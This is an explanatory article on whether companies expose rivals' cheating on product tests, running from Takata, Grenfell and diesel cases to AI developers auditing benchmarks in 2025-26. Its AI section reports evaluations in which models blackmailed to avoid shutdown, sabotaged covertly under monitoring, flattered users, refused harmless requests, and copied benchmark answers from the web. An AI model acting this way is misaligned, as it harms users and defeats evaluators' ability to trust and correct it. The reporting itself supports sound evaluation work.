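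With enough official testing, companies stop testing one another, and compliance can fall. In one of Plambeck and Taylor's examples, the regulator tests one of two companies much more than before. That company's chance of complying falls from 6.9 to 4.6 per cent, while the other's rises from 58 to 87 per cent. The second company expects to have the market to itself more often, so it spends more to keep its own product on sale. The first expects to face a stronger competitor, so it puts in less effort. In another example, removing all official testing raises both companies' chances of complying, from 83.5 to 86.6 per cent and from 2.1 to 3.8 per cent.

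Plambeck and Taylor chose these numbers to prove that the effect is possible in the model, and the numbers don't show that it is common. They present no measurements of whether companies stopped testing one another when a regulator started. They recommend that in suitable markets the regulator wait for a competitor's evidence and test only to confirm it.

In the 2015 version of the study, the chance of detecting a violation also depends on the number of companies. As that number grows, each company earns less from selling its product and so spends less on compliance. At first this makes testing more attractive, because there are more violations to find. After a point, the companies doing the testing are so likely to be blocked themselves that they have little to gain by removing a competitor. Detection is therefore most likely with a moderate number of competitors. In the abstract of the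 published version, Plambeck and Taylor recommend the approach for "large or concentrated markets" with strong brands, which puts more weight on having few competitors.

Larger fines have a similar double effect. They always make companies try harder to comply, but above a certain level they reduce the chance that anyone detects a violation, because a competitor that has probably complied is not worth testing. The number of undetected violations may still fall, since companies commit fewer of them. But a regulator that doubles the fine cannot assume that competitors will keep testing as much as before.

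The penalty could also be losing a label, as with Energy Star, instead of a ban on sales. In the model this stops weak brands from profiting, because a product without the label has to sell for less. But established companies then try less hard to comply, since they can still sell a product that fails. A voluntary label also depends on trust. If shoppers assume the label means nothing, no company gains by exposing a false one, so nobody tests or complies, and the assumption becomes true. Plambeck and Taylor think that testing by competitors made Energy Star work while people trusted the label, and that publicity about violations damaged that trust.

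### Where the assumptions fail

The model's most important assumption is that every report is correct. A company reports a competitor only when its test has produced real evidence, and the regulator always confirms the evidence and acts on it. This is fairly realistic for cadmium in a cable, but it fits other cases badly. More than a year after LG admitted its refrigerators' energy use, the company and the Department of Energy were still arguing in court over what the test required. Great Wall has apparently never had a public answer about BYD, and American highway officials kept paying for Trinity's guardrails after Joshua Harman had shown them the change. If a company expects officials to do nothing, its expected gain is smaller than the table shows, and a gain of $1.6 million can shrink until the company has no reason to test.

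The model also treats violations as accidents. A company can lower the risk by spending more on its suppliers and factories, but never knows for certain whether its product complies. This describes Sony's cables reasonably well, but not Bolar, which knew it had sent a laboratory another company's medicine. A deliberate cheat can also spend money on avoiding detection, by designing the product for the test or keeping the evidence out of competitors' reach. In the model, more testing always makes detection more likely, but this is not true of a product designed for the test.

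Companies in the model also decide only once and all at the same time, so none can respond to a complaint with one of its own. Real companies compete every year. One that knows of a fault in its own product may avoid testing a competitor's, even when the table shows a large profit from testing, for fear that the competitor will retaliate and find the fault.

The reward for testing rivals' products also depends on how easily companies can increase production. Plambeck and Taylor assume that each company has already decided how much to make, so blocking one makes the product scarcer and lets the others charge more. They acknowledge that this may not hold where companies can quickly make more and compete on price. If a report only informs shoppers of a defect, the accused company may cut its price and take sales from the accuser. A company might then do better not to report its rival.

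Finally, the model leaves out collusion, although Plambeck and Taylor warn that a small number of competitors might agree not to test one another. Regulators try to encourage reports by promising anonymity, but officials in California and Britain told Plambeck and Taylor they suspected that this did not work when only a few competitors could have made the report.

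## Rivals that knew and did not report, and how often rivals are the source

The known cases in which a company exposed a rival's cheating cannot show how often companies notice cheating and say nothing. If companies reported only ten cheats, the public would hear of ten, whether the companies had spotted ten or a thousand. Outsiders usually learn what a silent company knew only when a lawsuit or public inquiry opens its files.

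The best available figures come from two large studies of who exposed frauds. Competitors were the source in at most a few per cent of cases, but neither study was about certification tests.

### How often a competitor is the source

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at American companies with at least $750 million in assets. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004, then removed those against foreign or smaller companies, those that judges had dismissed, and those that settled for less than $3 million, which were more likely to be frivolous. For each remaining case, they searched about 800 news articles to find out who first brought the fraud to light. In the Enron case, for example, they credit the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal and not Sherron Watkins, the employee whom the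 press called the whistleblower.

The companies' own managers or directors revealed 74 of the frauds. The table shows who revealed the other 142, and how the count changed when Dyck and colleagues allowed for hidden short sellers. Short sellers profit when a share price falls, and they have good reason to conceal that they were the source. The researchers credited them with a case if bets against the company had risen unusually high in the three months before the news.

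| Who revealed the fraud | First count | After the adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 26 (17.1%) |
| Short sellers | 5 | 22 (14.5%) |
| Financial analysts | 24 | 21 (13.8%) |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 20 (13.2%) |
| Media | 22 | 20 (13.2%) |
| Auditors | 16 | 16 (10.5%) |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 10 | 10 (6.6%) |
| Clients or competitors | 9 | 7 (4.6%) |
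| Shareholders | 5 | 5 (3.3%) |
| Law firms | 5 | 5 (3.3%) |
| Total | 142 | 152 |

Clients and competitors together revealed 6.3 per cent of these frauds on the first count and 4.6 per cent on the second. Dyck and colleagues do not separate the two groups, and in their list of definitions they call what seems to be the same category "clients & suppliers". Competitors may therefore account for very few of the nine cases, or none. The frauds in this category were fairly small. When Dyck and colleagues weighted each case by the fines and settlements that followed, the category's share fell to 1.8 per cent.

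The other figure comes from *Occupational Fraud 2026*, the latest survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, which covers 2,402 cases that examiners investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips uncovered 43 per cent of the frauds, nearly three times as many as the next most common method. Employees gave 55 per cent of the tips, customers 21 per cent and competitors 2 per cent. This suggests that competitors' tips uncovered a little under 1 per cent of all the frauds (2 per cent of 43 per cent).

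Neither percentage applies directly to cheating on tests. Dyck and colleagues studied cases in which shareholders sued, usually after bad news had lowered the share price, and many false labels would never lower it. ACFE counts people who enrich themselves at their employer's expense, for example by sending it false invoices. An engineer who understates a car's running resistance is trying to help his employer, so he would not normally be counted.

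Competitors are also badly placed to see the frauds in these studies, because they cannot read another company's invoices. They can buy its refrigerator and measure the electricity it uses, so their share of the cheating uncovered on product tests is probably higher than 1 or 5 per cent, though nobody seems to have measured it.

Both studies also miss competitors that work through someone else. Dyck and colleagues credited journalists with a discovery if the article gave no other source, so a company that secretly briefed a reporter would not appear. A private complaint to a regulator could be missed in the same way. Regulators, including the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the media account for 50 of the 152 adjusted cases. If competitors had prompted a fifth of those 50, that would add ten cases to their total, more than the whole category of clients and competitors now contains.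 In ACFE's survey, 14 per cent of tips were anonymous. The generic drug scandal could easily have been counted as a discovery by Congress, because Mylan's part stayed secret for almost a year.

### Autoliv and the cheaper airbag

The airbag maker Autoliv judged a rival's product dangerous about ten years before the first recalls. In the late 1990s General Motors asked Autoliv, then its supplier, to match the price of a new airbag from the Japanese company Takata or risk losing General Motors' business. Linda Rink, an Autoliv scientist who worked on the General Motors account, said Takata's version was up to 30 per cent cheaper. She and her former colleagues told their story to the New York Times, and the Anchorage Daily News reprinted the article as *The quest to save a few dollars per air bag led to a deadly crisis* (2016).

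An airbag fills with gas from a propellant that burns inside a metal canister called an inflator. Autoliv's chemists took Takata's airbags apart and found that the propellant contained ammonium nitrate, which moisture and temperature changes can make unstable. One of the chemists, Chris Hock, remembered setting off a mock inflator filled with the compound and destroying the equipment that held it. Autoliv refused to copy the design, according to its head chemist at the time, Robert Taylor.

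It is much less clear whom Autoliv warned. It evidently told General Motors that it would not match the design, but Taylor's quoted words do not show whether it explained the danger. The former scientists "understood" that Autoliv had alerted other carmakers too, which is weaker than saying they had sent or seen a warning. Autoliv would not discuss its dealings with customers. Honda, Mitsubishi and Toyota said they had found no relevant information from the period, while General Motors and Fiat Chrysler declined to comment. Gardner Business Media's *Lawsuits Claim Carmakers Ignored Faulty Takata Airbag Inflators* reports that later lawsuits claimed Autoliv had warned General Motors and Fiat Chrysler, though those claims alone do not prove that it did.

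None of these accounts mentions a report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator. A consortium of carmakers set the specifications for airbags, with little involvement from the regulator. Autoliv could still have written to NHTSA, but no certifier was responsible for checking a competitor's complaint about the propellant.

Autoliv also had commercial reasons to be careful. Its customers included Chrysler, Ford, Honda, Mazda, Mitsubishi and Toyota, and several began buying Takata's new airbags in the early to mid-2000s while still buying from Autoliv. A complaint to the regulator about Takata's airbags would also have been a complaint about those customers' cars. If Autoliv had warned only the carmakers, they could have taken the warning as a sales pitch from a supplier that Takata had just undercut.

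Honda told the newspaper that the industry did not understand in the late 1990s that ammonium nitrate propellants were risky. This is hard to believe of the industry as a whole, since published studies had described the compound's instability for decades. In 2003 an expert at TRW, another airbag maker, gave a presentation on its "well-known issues". TRW used ammonium nitrate itself, with precautions such as freeze-drying and a pressure release valve, but gave it up in 2006 because those precautions cost too much. The carmakers' consortium called for extra stability tests of ammonium nitrate inflators in 2004, but apparently nobody enforced this.

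Autoliv's evidence might not have persuaded a regulator anyway. Its mock inflator blew up immediately, whereas the Takata inflators that had killed at least 14 people by August 2016 had usually spent years in hot, humid places. Orbital ATK, an aerospace company, investigated the ruptures. Its *Inflator Rupture Root Cause Summary Report* identifies three factors that all had to be present, including propellant with no drying agent and long exposure to repeated high temperatures and moisture. A new Takata airbag could therefore work properly. Autoliv had found the right compound, but it would have needed a long ageing test to prove that Takata's own inflators would fail.

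### Takata's false test data

Takata also cheated on its tests, but there is no sign that Autoliv knew. Takata admitted that from 2000 to 2015 it had given carmakers false and manipulated test data that made its inflators look better than they were, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Takata Corporation Pleads Guilty, Sentenced to Pay $1 Billion in Criminal Penalties*. The $1 billion included $850 million for carmakers' recall costs and $125 million for people its airbags had injured. NHTSA separately found evidence that Takata had given customers "selective, incomplete or inaccurate data", and imposed a $200 million civil penalty.

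A former Takata engineer described how workers at a factory in Georgia cheated on a test for leaks. They put a little helium into each inflator and placed it in a vacuum, where escaping helium would reveal a leak. When an inflator failed, they tested it again and again until it had no helium left to lose, and it passed. They gave it a new bar code so that nobody could trace the earlier failures. The engineer said he had questioned his bosses about this in 2001, and they had told him not to come to any more meetings.

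Autoliv could not have discovered the test fraud by taking an airbag apart, because the evidence was in Takata's factory and in Takata's reports to customers. Autoliv's analysis also dates from before the period covered by Takata's admission. Autoliv recognised a hazard and may have told too few people about it, but it is not an example of a rival that kept quiet about test fraud.

The carmakers received the false data, so they had more chance to catch it. Honda said it learned of the manipulated leak tests only when its lawyers questioned the engineer. The Department of Justice treated the carmakers as victims, while the newspaper blamed them in its investigation for pressing suppliers to put cost first. Both views can be right, because a customer that badly wants a cheaper part has little reason to doubt the test results that let it buy one.

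### How Celotex copied Kingspan

Celotex, a British insulation maker, realised that a competitor was relying on a misleading fire test and then rigged a test of its own, according to the final report of the Grenfell Tower Inquiry, published in September 2024. The inquiry investigated the June 2017 fire that killed 72 people in a London block of flats.

British guidance generally discouraged combustible insulation on buildings taller than 18 metres, but a builder could still use it as part of a wall that had passed a large-scale fire test under the BS 8414 standard. A laboratory builds a full-size section of the wall, with its insulation and cladding, and lights a large fire at the bottom. A pass applies only to that combination of materials, because the same insulation may burn very differently behind different cladding.

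Kingspan, a larger company, had sold its K15 insulation as suitable for tall buildings in general, based on a single test in 2005. The inquiry concluded that Kingspan knew this claim was false. The tested wall was not typical of those on real buildings, and Kingspan continued to use the result after changing K15's composition in 2006. Walls containing the new version performed disastrously in later tests, but Kingspan kept selling it.

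Celotex wanted to sell its plastic foam to the same builders as Kingspan. When its staff looked into how Kingspan's K15 had got into the market, they saw that the test did not justify the way Kingspan was selling it. They could have complained, but this might have closed the market for tall buildings to all combustible foam, including theirs.

Celotex instead had the Building Research Establishment, a formerly government-owned laboratory, test a wall containing its own foam. The first wall failed in early 2014. Celotex put fire-resistant magnesium oxide boards in critical places in a second wall, which passed in May. The laboratory's report left out the boards, and the inquiry found that the laboratory had been complicit. Celotex then sold the foam, under the name RS5000, as acceptable for buildings above 18 metres. RS5000 made up most of the insulation on Grenfell Tower.

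Celotex has said that later independent tests showed the wall in its marketing literature met the safety criteria. Even if that is true, the company did not know it when it used the rigged result. The inquiry had earlier found that the fire spread so fast mainly because of the plastic-filled cladding panels, which neither company made.

In Plambeck and Taylor's model, a company that catches a competitor cheating always reports it, so the model leaves out Celotex's choice to imitate Kingspan instead. Celotex stood to gain more from imitation than from reporting, because Kingspan's K15 had shown that customers and inspectors would accept a weak claim. Once Celotex had rigged its own test, it also had a strong reason not to draw attention to Kingspan's.

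### The German carmakers' agreement

Rivals can also agree not to compete on what a test measures. In July 2021 the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million for such an agreement with Daimler, the maker of Mercedes cars. Volkswagen's subsidiaries Audi and Porsche also took part. The companies' engineers had met regularly to discuss cleaning diesel exhaust, and the Commission found that the illegal conduct lasted from June 2009 to October 2014.

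Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Many diesel cars remove most of them by injecting a liquid called AdBlue into the exhaust, and a larger dose removes more. A car with a 16-litre AdBlue tank that uses one litre every 1,000 kilometres can go 16,000 kilometres between refills, so a garage can refill the tank at a routine service. If the maker doubles the dose, the tank is empty after 8,000 kilometres. The maker then has to fit a bigger tank or ask drivers to refill it themselves, and either could put off buyers.

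The carmakers reached an understanding on the size of AdBlue tanks, how far a car should go between refills and its average AdBlue use. Each could then be fairly sure that the others would not unexpectedly release a cleaner car. The Commission said that all of them had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required. It punished them for avoiding competition, not for failing or falsifying an emissions test.

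This kind of agreement also makes it less likely that anyone will catch a cheat, because companies that have settled on a modest target have less need to study one another's cars.

Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel to the Commission. Under the EU's leniency policy, the first member to report a secret cartel can avoid the whole fine, and members that cooperate later can get a reduction, as Volkswagen did. This gives members a reason to report even though doing so incriminates them. It also makes waiting risky, since another member may report first.

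But leniency rewards only companies that took part in the agreement. Autoliv had no fine to avoid by reporting Takata, and neither would a carmaker that discovered a rival's false test results on its own. Celotex had something to confess, but it had copied Kingspan without an agreement, so cartel leniency would not have helped it.

### Did rivals know about Volkswagen's software?

In Volkswagen's separate and more famous emissions scandal, the company admitted in September 2015 that it had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an official test and cleaned the exhaust properly only during the test. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments. They were working for a non-profit group, the International Council on Clean Transportation, not for a competitor.

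There seems to be no public evidence that a rival carmaker knew what the software did. When the European Commission opened its formal investigation into the cartel in 2018, it said it had no indication that the companies had coordinated their use of illegal test-cheating devices. One company could still have discovered another's software without any coordination. BMW's and Daimler's engineers had discussed AdBlue consumption with Volkswagen's for years, so they may have known enough about diesel exhaust to wonder how its cars passed the tests. But that is speculation, and it would not show that they knew of the fraud.

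A rival could have repeated the road tests, but it might have held back because it had something similar to hide. In 2020 Daimler agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle American allegations, which it denied, that its diesel cars contained undisclosed emissions software. A company in that position would have taken a risk by encouraging regulators to test diesel cars on the road. The big tobacco companies were in much the same position over ventilated filters.

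### The cost of losing a customer

The clearest figures on how reporting a fraud can harm whoever reports it are for auditors, the outside accountants whom companies pay to check their books. In Dyck and colleagues' study, half of the auditors that exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year. Auditors that had missed or kept quiet about a fraud lost the client in 14 or 15 per cent of cases, and the normal rate for large companies was 5 per cent. The first group included only 16 auditors, so the exact proportion means little, but the difference is large.

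A supplier like Autoliv faces a problem similar to an auditor's when it shares customers with a rival. A carmaker that has to recall its cars may blame the company that told the regulator.

A large reward can change this calculation. Dyck and colleagues found that employees revealed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. They think the main reason is the False Claims Act, the law that Joshua Harman used against Trinity. The American government pays for much of the country's health care, so health care employees have a better chance of claiming a share of the money recovered. Successful claimants in the study received $46.7 million on average.

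The Act offers little to a company whose rival sells mainly to private buyers, and Britain had no comparable reward for an insulation maker that wanted to expose Kingspan.

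## AI developers examining one another's results, 2025 and 2026

Some AI developers have been more willing than Autoliv or Celotex to criticise a competitor in public. In 2025 and 2026 they disputed a rival's chart, audited a popular leaderboard, tested each other's models for dangerous behaviour and found benchmark answers stored in several companies' models. Developers do not need a particular score to sell a model, so no certification test was involved, but they advertise their scores much as refrigerator makers advertise an efficiency label. The developers mostly found weak tests and seldom showed that a company had cheated.

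### One attempt or a vote of 64

*Grok 3 Beta* (2025), published on 19 February by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, reported a score of 93.3 per cent on that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students. The exam was a week old, so the model was unlikely to have seen the answers in training. xAI labelled the score "cons@64" (consensus at 64), which means that the model answered each question 64 times and its most frequent answer counted.

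Suppose a model takes a 15-question exam in which every answer is a whole number. It always gets nine questions right and always gets one wrong. It answers each of the other five correctly in 40 per cent of its attempts, and its wrong answers are spread over many different numbers. With one attempt at each question, it will average 11 right answers (9 + 5 × 0.4), or 73.3 per cent. If it instead makes 64 attempts at each question and submits its most common answer, it will score 14, or 93.3 per cent, because the right answer to each of the five harder questions will appear about 26 times, far more often than any single wrong one. The model is no better at mathematics, but it has used 64 times as much computing. Voting in this way would not help if the model kept making the same mistake, because that mistake would be its most common answer.

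xAI's chart compared Grok 3 with OpenAI's o3-mini-high. OpenAI staff objected that xAI had left out their model's cons@64 score, according to Inside Telecom's *xAI's Grok 3 Sparks Debate Over AI Benchmarks*. A reader could therefore compare a vote by one model with a single attempt by the other. Igor Babuschkin of xAI replied that OpenAI had published misleading charts too, although OpenAI's had compared its own models with one another (Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* covers the exchange).

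The comparison was misleading, but xAI had not cheated on the exam. It said in its announcement that 93.3 per cent was a cons@64 score, and voting is a legitimate way to use a model. OpenAI's staff were the most likely to notice the problem because the missing number was for their own product. They did not need to test Grok 3, and anyone could check their complaint by looking at the chart.

### Testing many versions and publishing the best

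xAI also advertised a score of 1402 on Chatbot Arena, where an early version of Grok 3 had competed under the code name "chocolate". Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which anyone can type in a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Its operators calculate scores with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of winning depends only on the gap between two scores:

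chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64 per cent of the votes that aren't ties, and one with a 17-point lead about 52 per cent.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, objected to how some companies obtained their scores. They found that these companies could enter several unreleased versions of a model under code names, see how each one scored and publish only the best result. Eight of the 13 authors worked for Cohere, an AI developer whose models compete on the leaderboard, and the others worked at universities or a non-profit institute. The team began investigating after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer votes than its competitors' models.

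This raises the published score even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose a company enters identical copies of a model whose true score is 1200, and random variation in the votes gives each measured score a standard deviation of 10 points.

| Copies entered | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1200 |
| 2 | 1206 |
| 10 | 1215 |
| 27 | 1220 |
| 50 | 1222 |

A competitor that enters one equally good model can expect only 1200. If the versions differ in quality, the gain is larger and part of it is real, because the company can release the better one. But it will choose the version Arena's voters prefer, which may not be the best for other purposes.

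In March 2025, the researchers entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B on the real leaderboard without telling the operators they were the same. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Aya model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

To find out how common the practice was, Singh and colleagues sampled about 5,800 Arena contests between January and March 2025. They counted 27 unreleased models from Meta, all tested in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google. Amazon had seven, according to the technology site The Decoder. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate image leaderboard, for a total of 43. No academic laboratory had any. In the conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the researchers attributed the 27 versions to "one provider" without naming Meta.

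The researchers also combined records of 2 million Arena contests, covering 243 models, to see which companies received the public's questions and votes. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the data. Because companies can train on this data, the researchers tested how much it would help. They trained one model without Arena data and another on a mixture containing 70 per cent Arena data. On ArenaHard, a related test, the second model won 49.9 per cent of the time, compared with 23.5 per cent for the first, but it did little better on other tasks.

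### The leaderboard operators' reply

Arena, which runs the leaderboard, denied that it favoured large companies. It said that any developer could enter as many unreleased models as it had capacity for, and that this policy had been public since March 2024. It had also helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, including image models, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. Singh and colleagues had counted four unreleased Cohere models on the main leaderboard, and said that Cohere had entered them for the experiments and had never tested privately before.

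Arena had a stronger argument about the size of the effect. It estimated that a company would gain only about 11 points from 50 versions with 3,000 votes, and that this gain would disappear as new votes came in. Both claims are plausible, because in the example above 50 copies would gain about 11 points if the standard deviation were 5 points instead of 10, and more votes reduce the role of luck.

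Singh and colleagues' simulation is a poor guide to the size of the gain. They report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one place, and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. The two figures cannot both be right for the same simulation, because testing more versions cannot reduce the expected best score. Arena also pointed out that the result depended on how much variation between versions the researchers assumed.

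Arena was less convincing about the two identical copies. It said the scores were not meaningfully different because their margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, overlapped. That is true, but a company that can choose between two equally valid scores will publish the higher one, and in this case that would have moved it past four competitors.

One disagreement seems to have been about definitions. Arena complained that the researchers had put open models' share of the data at 8.8 per cent, when it was really 40.9 per cent. The paper's figure was 8.9 per cent, and it covered only fully open-source models. Another 29.7 per cent went to models that anyone can download but whose makers keep other parts private. Together they make 38.6 per cent, close to Arena's figure.

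Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions of a model in parallel, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release. Its plans left out the researchers' main recommendation, which was to publish every score permanently. New votes can remove the benefit of luck, but the developer still gains from having chosen the version that voters like best.

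The Cohere researchers had therefore exposed a weak test. Arena's rules allowed private testing, so Meta's 27 versions are not evidence that it cheated. Meta came much closer to sample switching with the Llama 4 chatbot it entered publicly. Users criticised the entry without the help of a rival's audit, and Meta then acknowledged that it had optimised the chatbot for the leaderboard. The Decoder reports that the ordinary version, Maverick, did much worse there.

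### Anthropic and OpenAI test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran safety tests on each other's models by agreement. Both published their results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's part. Anthropic looked for misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that a developer would not want its model to take, such as helping a terrorist or blackmailing somebody to avoid being shut down.

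Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and ran the same tests on its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. OpenAI ran its own tests on Anthropic's models. Both companies used their commercial developer interfaces, and each relaxed some of its models' external safety filters. This let the testers see more of what a model would do by itself, but it also means the results do not show what an ordinary ChatGPT user would have received.

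For the largest test, Anthropic used an AI agent based on Claude to play the user and invent difficult situations. The agent held about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 longer ones. Another copy of Claude scored the answers, usually without being told which model had written them.

The researchers did not find severe misalignment in any model, but all six behaved badly in some situations:

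- GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were the most willing to help with crimes. They gave detailed advice on making drugs and bombs and on planning attacks, often after a simple request. Claude Opus 4 did some of the same things but resisted more, while Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 were more cautious.
- Every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 were especially likely to end up encouraging a simulated user's apparent delusions. Even o3 supported a simulated cancer patient's increasingly implausible belief that her doctor was poisoning her.
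- o3 refused harmless requests most often, in about 4 per cent of the extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.
- In a scenario that gave the model a reason to blackmail someone, o3 did so in 9 per cent of runs and o4-mini in 1 per cent. Anthropic had to modify the scenario for these two, so the figures are not comparable with those for other models.
- The Claude models were better at carrying out a hidden act of sabotage while another model watched. Anthropic thought most of this difference came from its test software, which put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage.

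Bowman and colleagues concluded that o3 and o4-mini were overall at least as well aligned as Anthropic's own models. A company gains little by praising a competitor's product, so this conclusion is more credible than the criticism of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The two companies had shown each other their results before publication to avoid misunderstandings. Knowing that the other was about to publish may also have encouraged each company to be polite, but there is no evidence that either softened its findings.

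The main limitation was Anthropic's tools, which the company had built for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with the simulated software in about 6 per cent of all conversations. The tools could not run o3-pro, OpenAI's leading reasoning model, or carry over a model's private reasoning from one turn to the next. The scores also depended on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 starting instructions. For these reasons, the researchers described broad differences rather than exact rankings.

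The joint exercises exposed neither cheating nor a weak official test. Anthropic used its own tests and did not try to reproduce OpenAI's published safety results, so it could not have discovered if any of them were false. Its researchers said OpenAI's findings gave them new evidence about Claude's alignment, robustness and instruction-following. They expected joint exercises to remain a small part of their safety testing because of the work involved, and thought publishing their test materials would let far more outsiders run the tests.

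### Answers in the training data

In February 2026 OpenAI published evidence that its own, Anthropic's and Google's models had been trained on problems or answers from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark. This fault is called contamination. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) also reports that some of the benchmark's tests rejected correct work.

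SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from public software projects. A model receives a description of each problem and the code from before a programmer fixed it, then writes its own fix, which hidden tests check. The original fixes are on the internet, so a company that trains a model on public code can easily include the answers in the training data by accident.

OpenAI used its model GPT-5 to test three others for contamination: its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each problem, GPT-5 had the description, the original fix and the tests, and up to 15 turns to draw out what the other model had memorized. Because GPT-5's questions could have given away the answer, another model checked the strongest cases for leaks.

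All three models reproduced material that could plausibly have come only from their training. GPT-5.2 produced an exact fix from a short extract of the description. Claude repeated a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini reproduced details of a problem's description and fix when given only its reference number. OpenAI published one example for each model but not how many of the 500 problems each had memorized, so the examples don't show which model's score had benefited most.

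To check for the other fault, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that its older model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 82 of these (59.4 per cent), or about 16 per cent of the 500 problems in the benchmark. They did not review the other 362. In one case, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the description did not mention. A good programmer would probably fail that test, but a model that had seen the original fix might pass.

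GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the information given. In its written reasoning on one of them, it identified from memory the software version that introduced the required feature.

OpenAI had mixed interests. It had created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, with three engineers reviewing each candidate problem, so it was criticising its own work as well as its own model. But it also stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other companies to do the same, and retiring a benchmark removes a comparison that competitors can advertise. The examples are still good evidence because anyone can compare them with the public code, but they do not show that any company trained on the answers deliberately.

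### The replacement was broken too

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where its contamination test had found fewer and milder cases. By early July 2026 it had withdrawn the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken.

An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents examined them under a researcher's supervision, and five software engineers separately reviewed each one. The agents found 200 broken tasks (27.4 per cent of the benchmark) and the engineers found 249 (34.1 per cent). The share depends on how strict the reviewer is. In the LessWrong forum discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, someone who had audited the whole set estimated that 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks were unsolvable, and said that the benchmark's maintainers had not replied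 to a report of the problem.

The best models' scores had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3 per cent must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of these tasks have tests that accept an incomplete fix. In others, the model may have guessed what the hidden tests required or found the original answer.

### Looking up the answers during the test

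Cursor, which makes a programming tool and its own AI models, had investigated that last possibility a few weeks earlier. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes how Cursor examined 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. (Hyrax (2026), a software company's blog, dates the post to 25 June.) An AI auditor read the full record of each attempt, without knowing whether the attempt had passed, and judged whether the model had worked out the fix itself or found an existing one.

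In 57 per cent of the attempts, Claude found the original fix or the corrected file on the public web and copied it almost exactly. In 9 per cent, it searched the project's stored history, which included changes made after the bug was reported. Of the attempts that passed, 63 per cent relied on an answer the model had retrieved.

Cursor then removed the history and blocked most internet access. Claude's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent, while the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7 to 54.0 per cent. The restrictions also changed the ranking on a related benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual.

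| Model | Open access | Restricted access | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.00% | 75.20% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |

Of these five, Composer drops from second place to last, and the older Claude Opus 4.6 rises from last to second. Cursor published evidence against its own product as well as Anthropic's, which makes its report more believable than one that found fault only with a competitor.

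The 63 per cent figure overstates how much Claude needed to look up answers. Its score on SWE-bench Pro would have fallen to about 32 per cent if it had been unable to solve any of the tasks for which it did so. The score fell only to 73 per cent, so Claude could apparently solve most of those tasks by itself when it had to. Jain also warns that how far the score falls depends on the instructions given to the model, and that Cursor's copy of the benchmark predated a correction that removed the later history.

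Cursor showed that the test was weak and that the models had found a way around it while taking it. Jain does not suggest that Anthropic told Claude to do this. He also does not accuse Anthropic of misreporting a score, since Cursor ran all the attempts itself.

Other organisations found the same weakness without examining a rival. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, had dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after catching some models copying solutions from the stored history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The developer Poolside caught its own model doing the same. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* says that the score of a model still in training rose by 20 per cent over a weekend to about 64 per cent, which would have put it first on the leaderboard. Staff became suspicious because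 its results on other benchmarks had not improved similarly.

OpenAI and Cursor both now favour tests built from unpublished material, and Cursor has its own, called CursorBench. Keeping the problems unpublished stops models from finding the answers online, but it also stops competitors from inspecting them. The faults in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro came to light because outsiders could read and run the tasks.

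## What rival AI developers could detect and report, and what stands in the way

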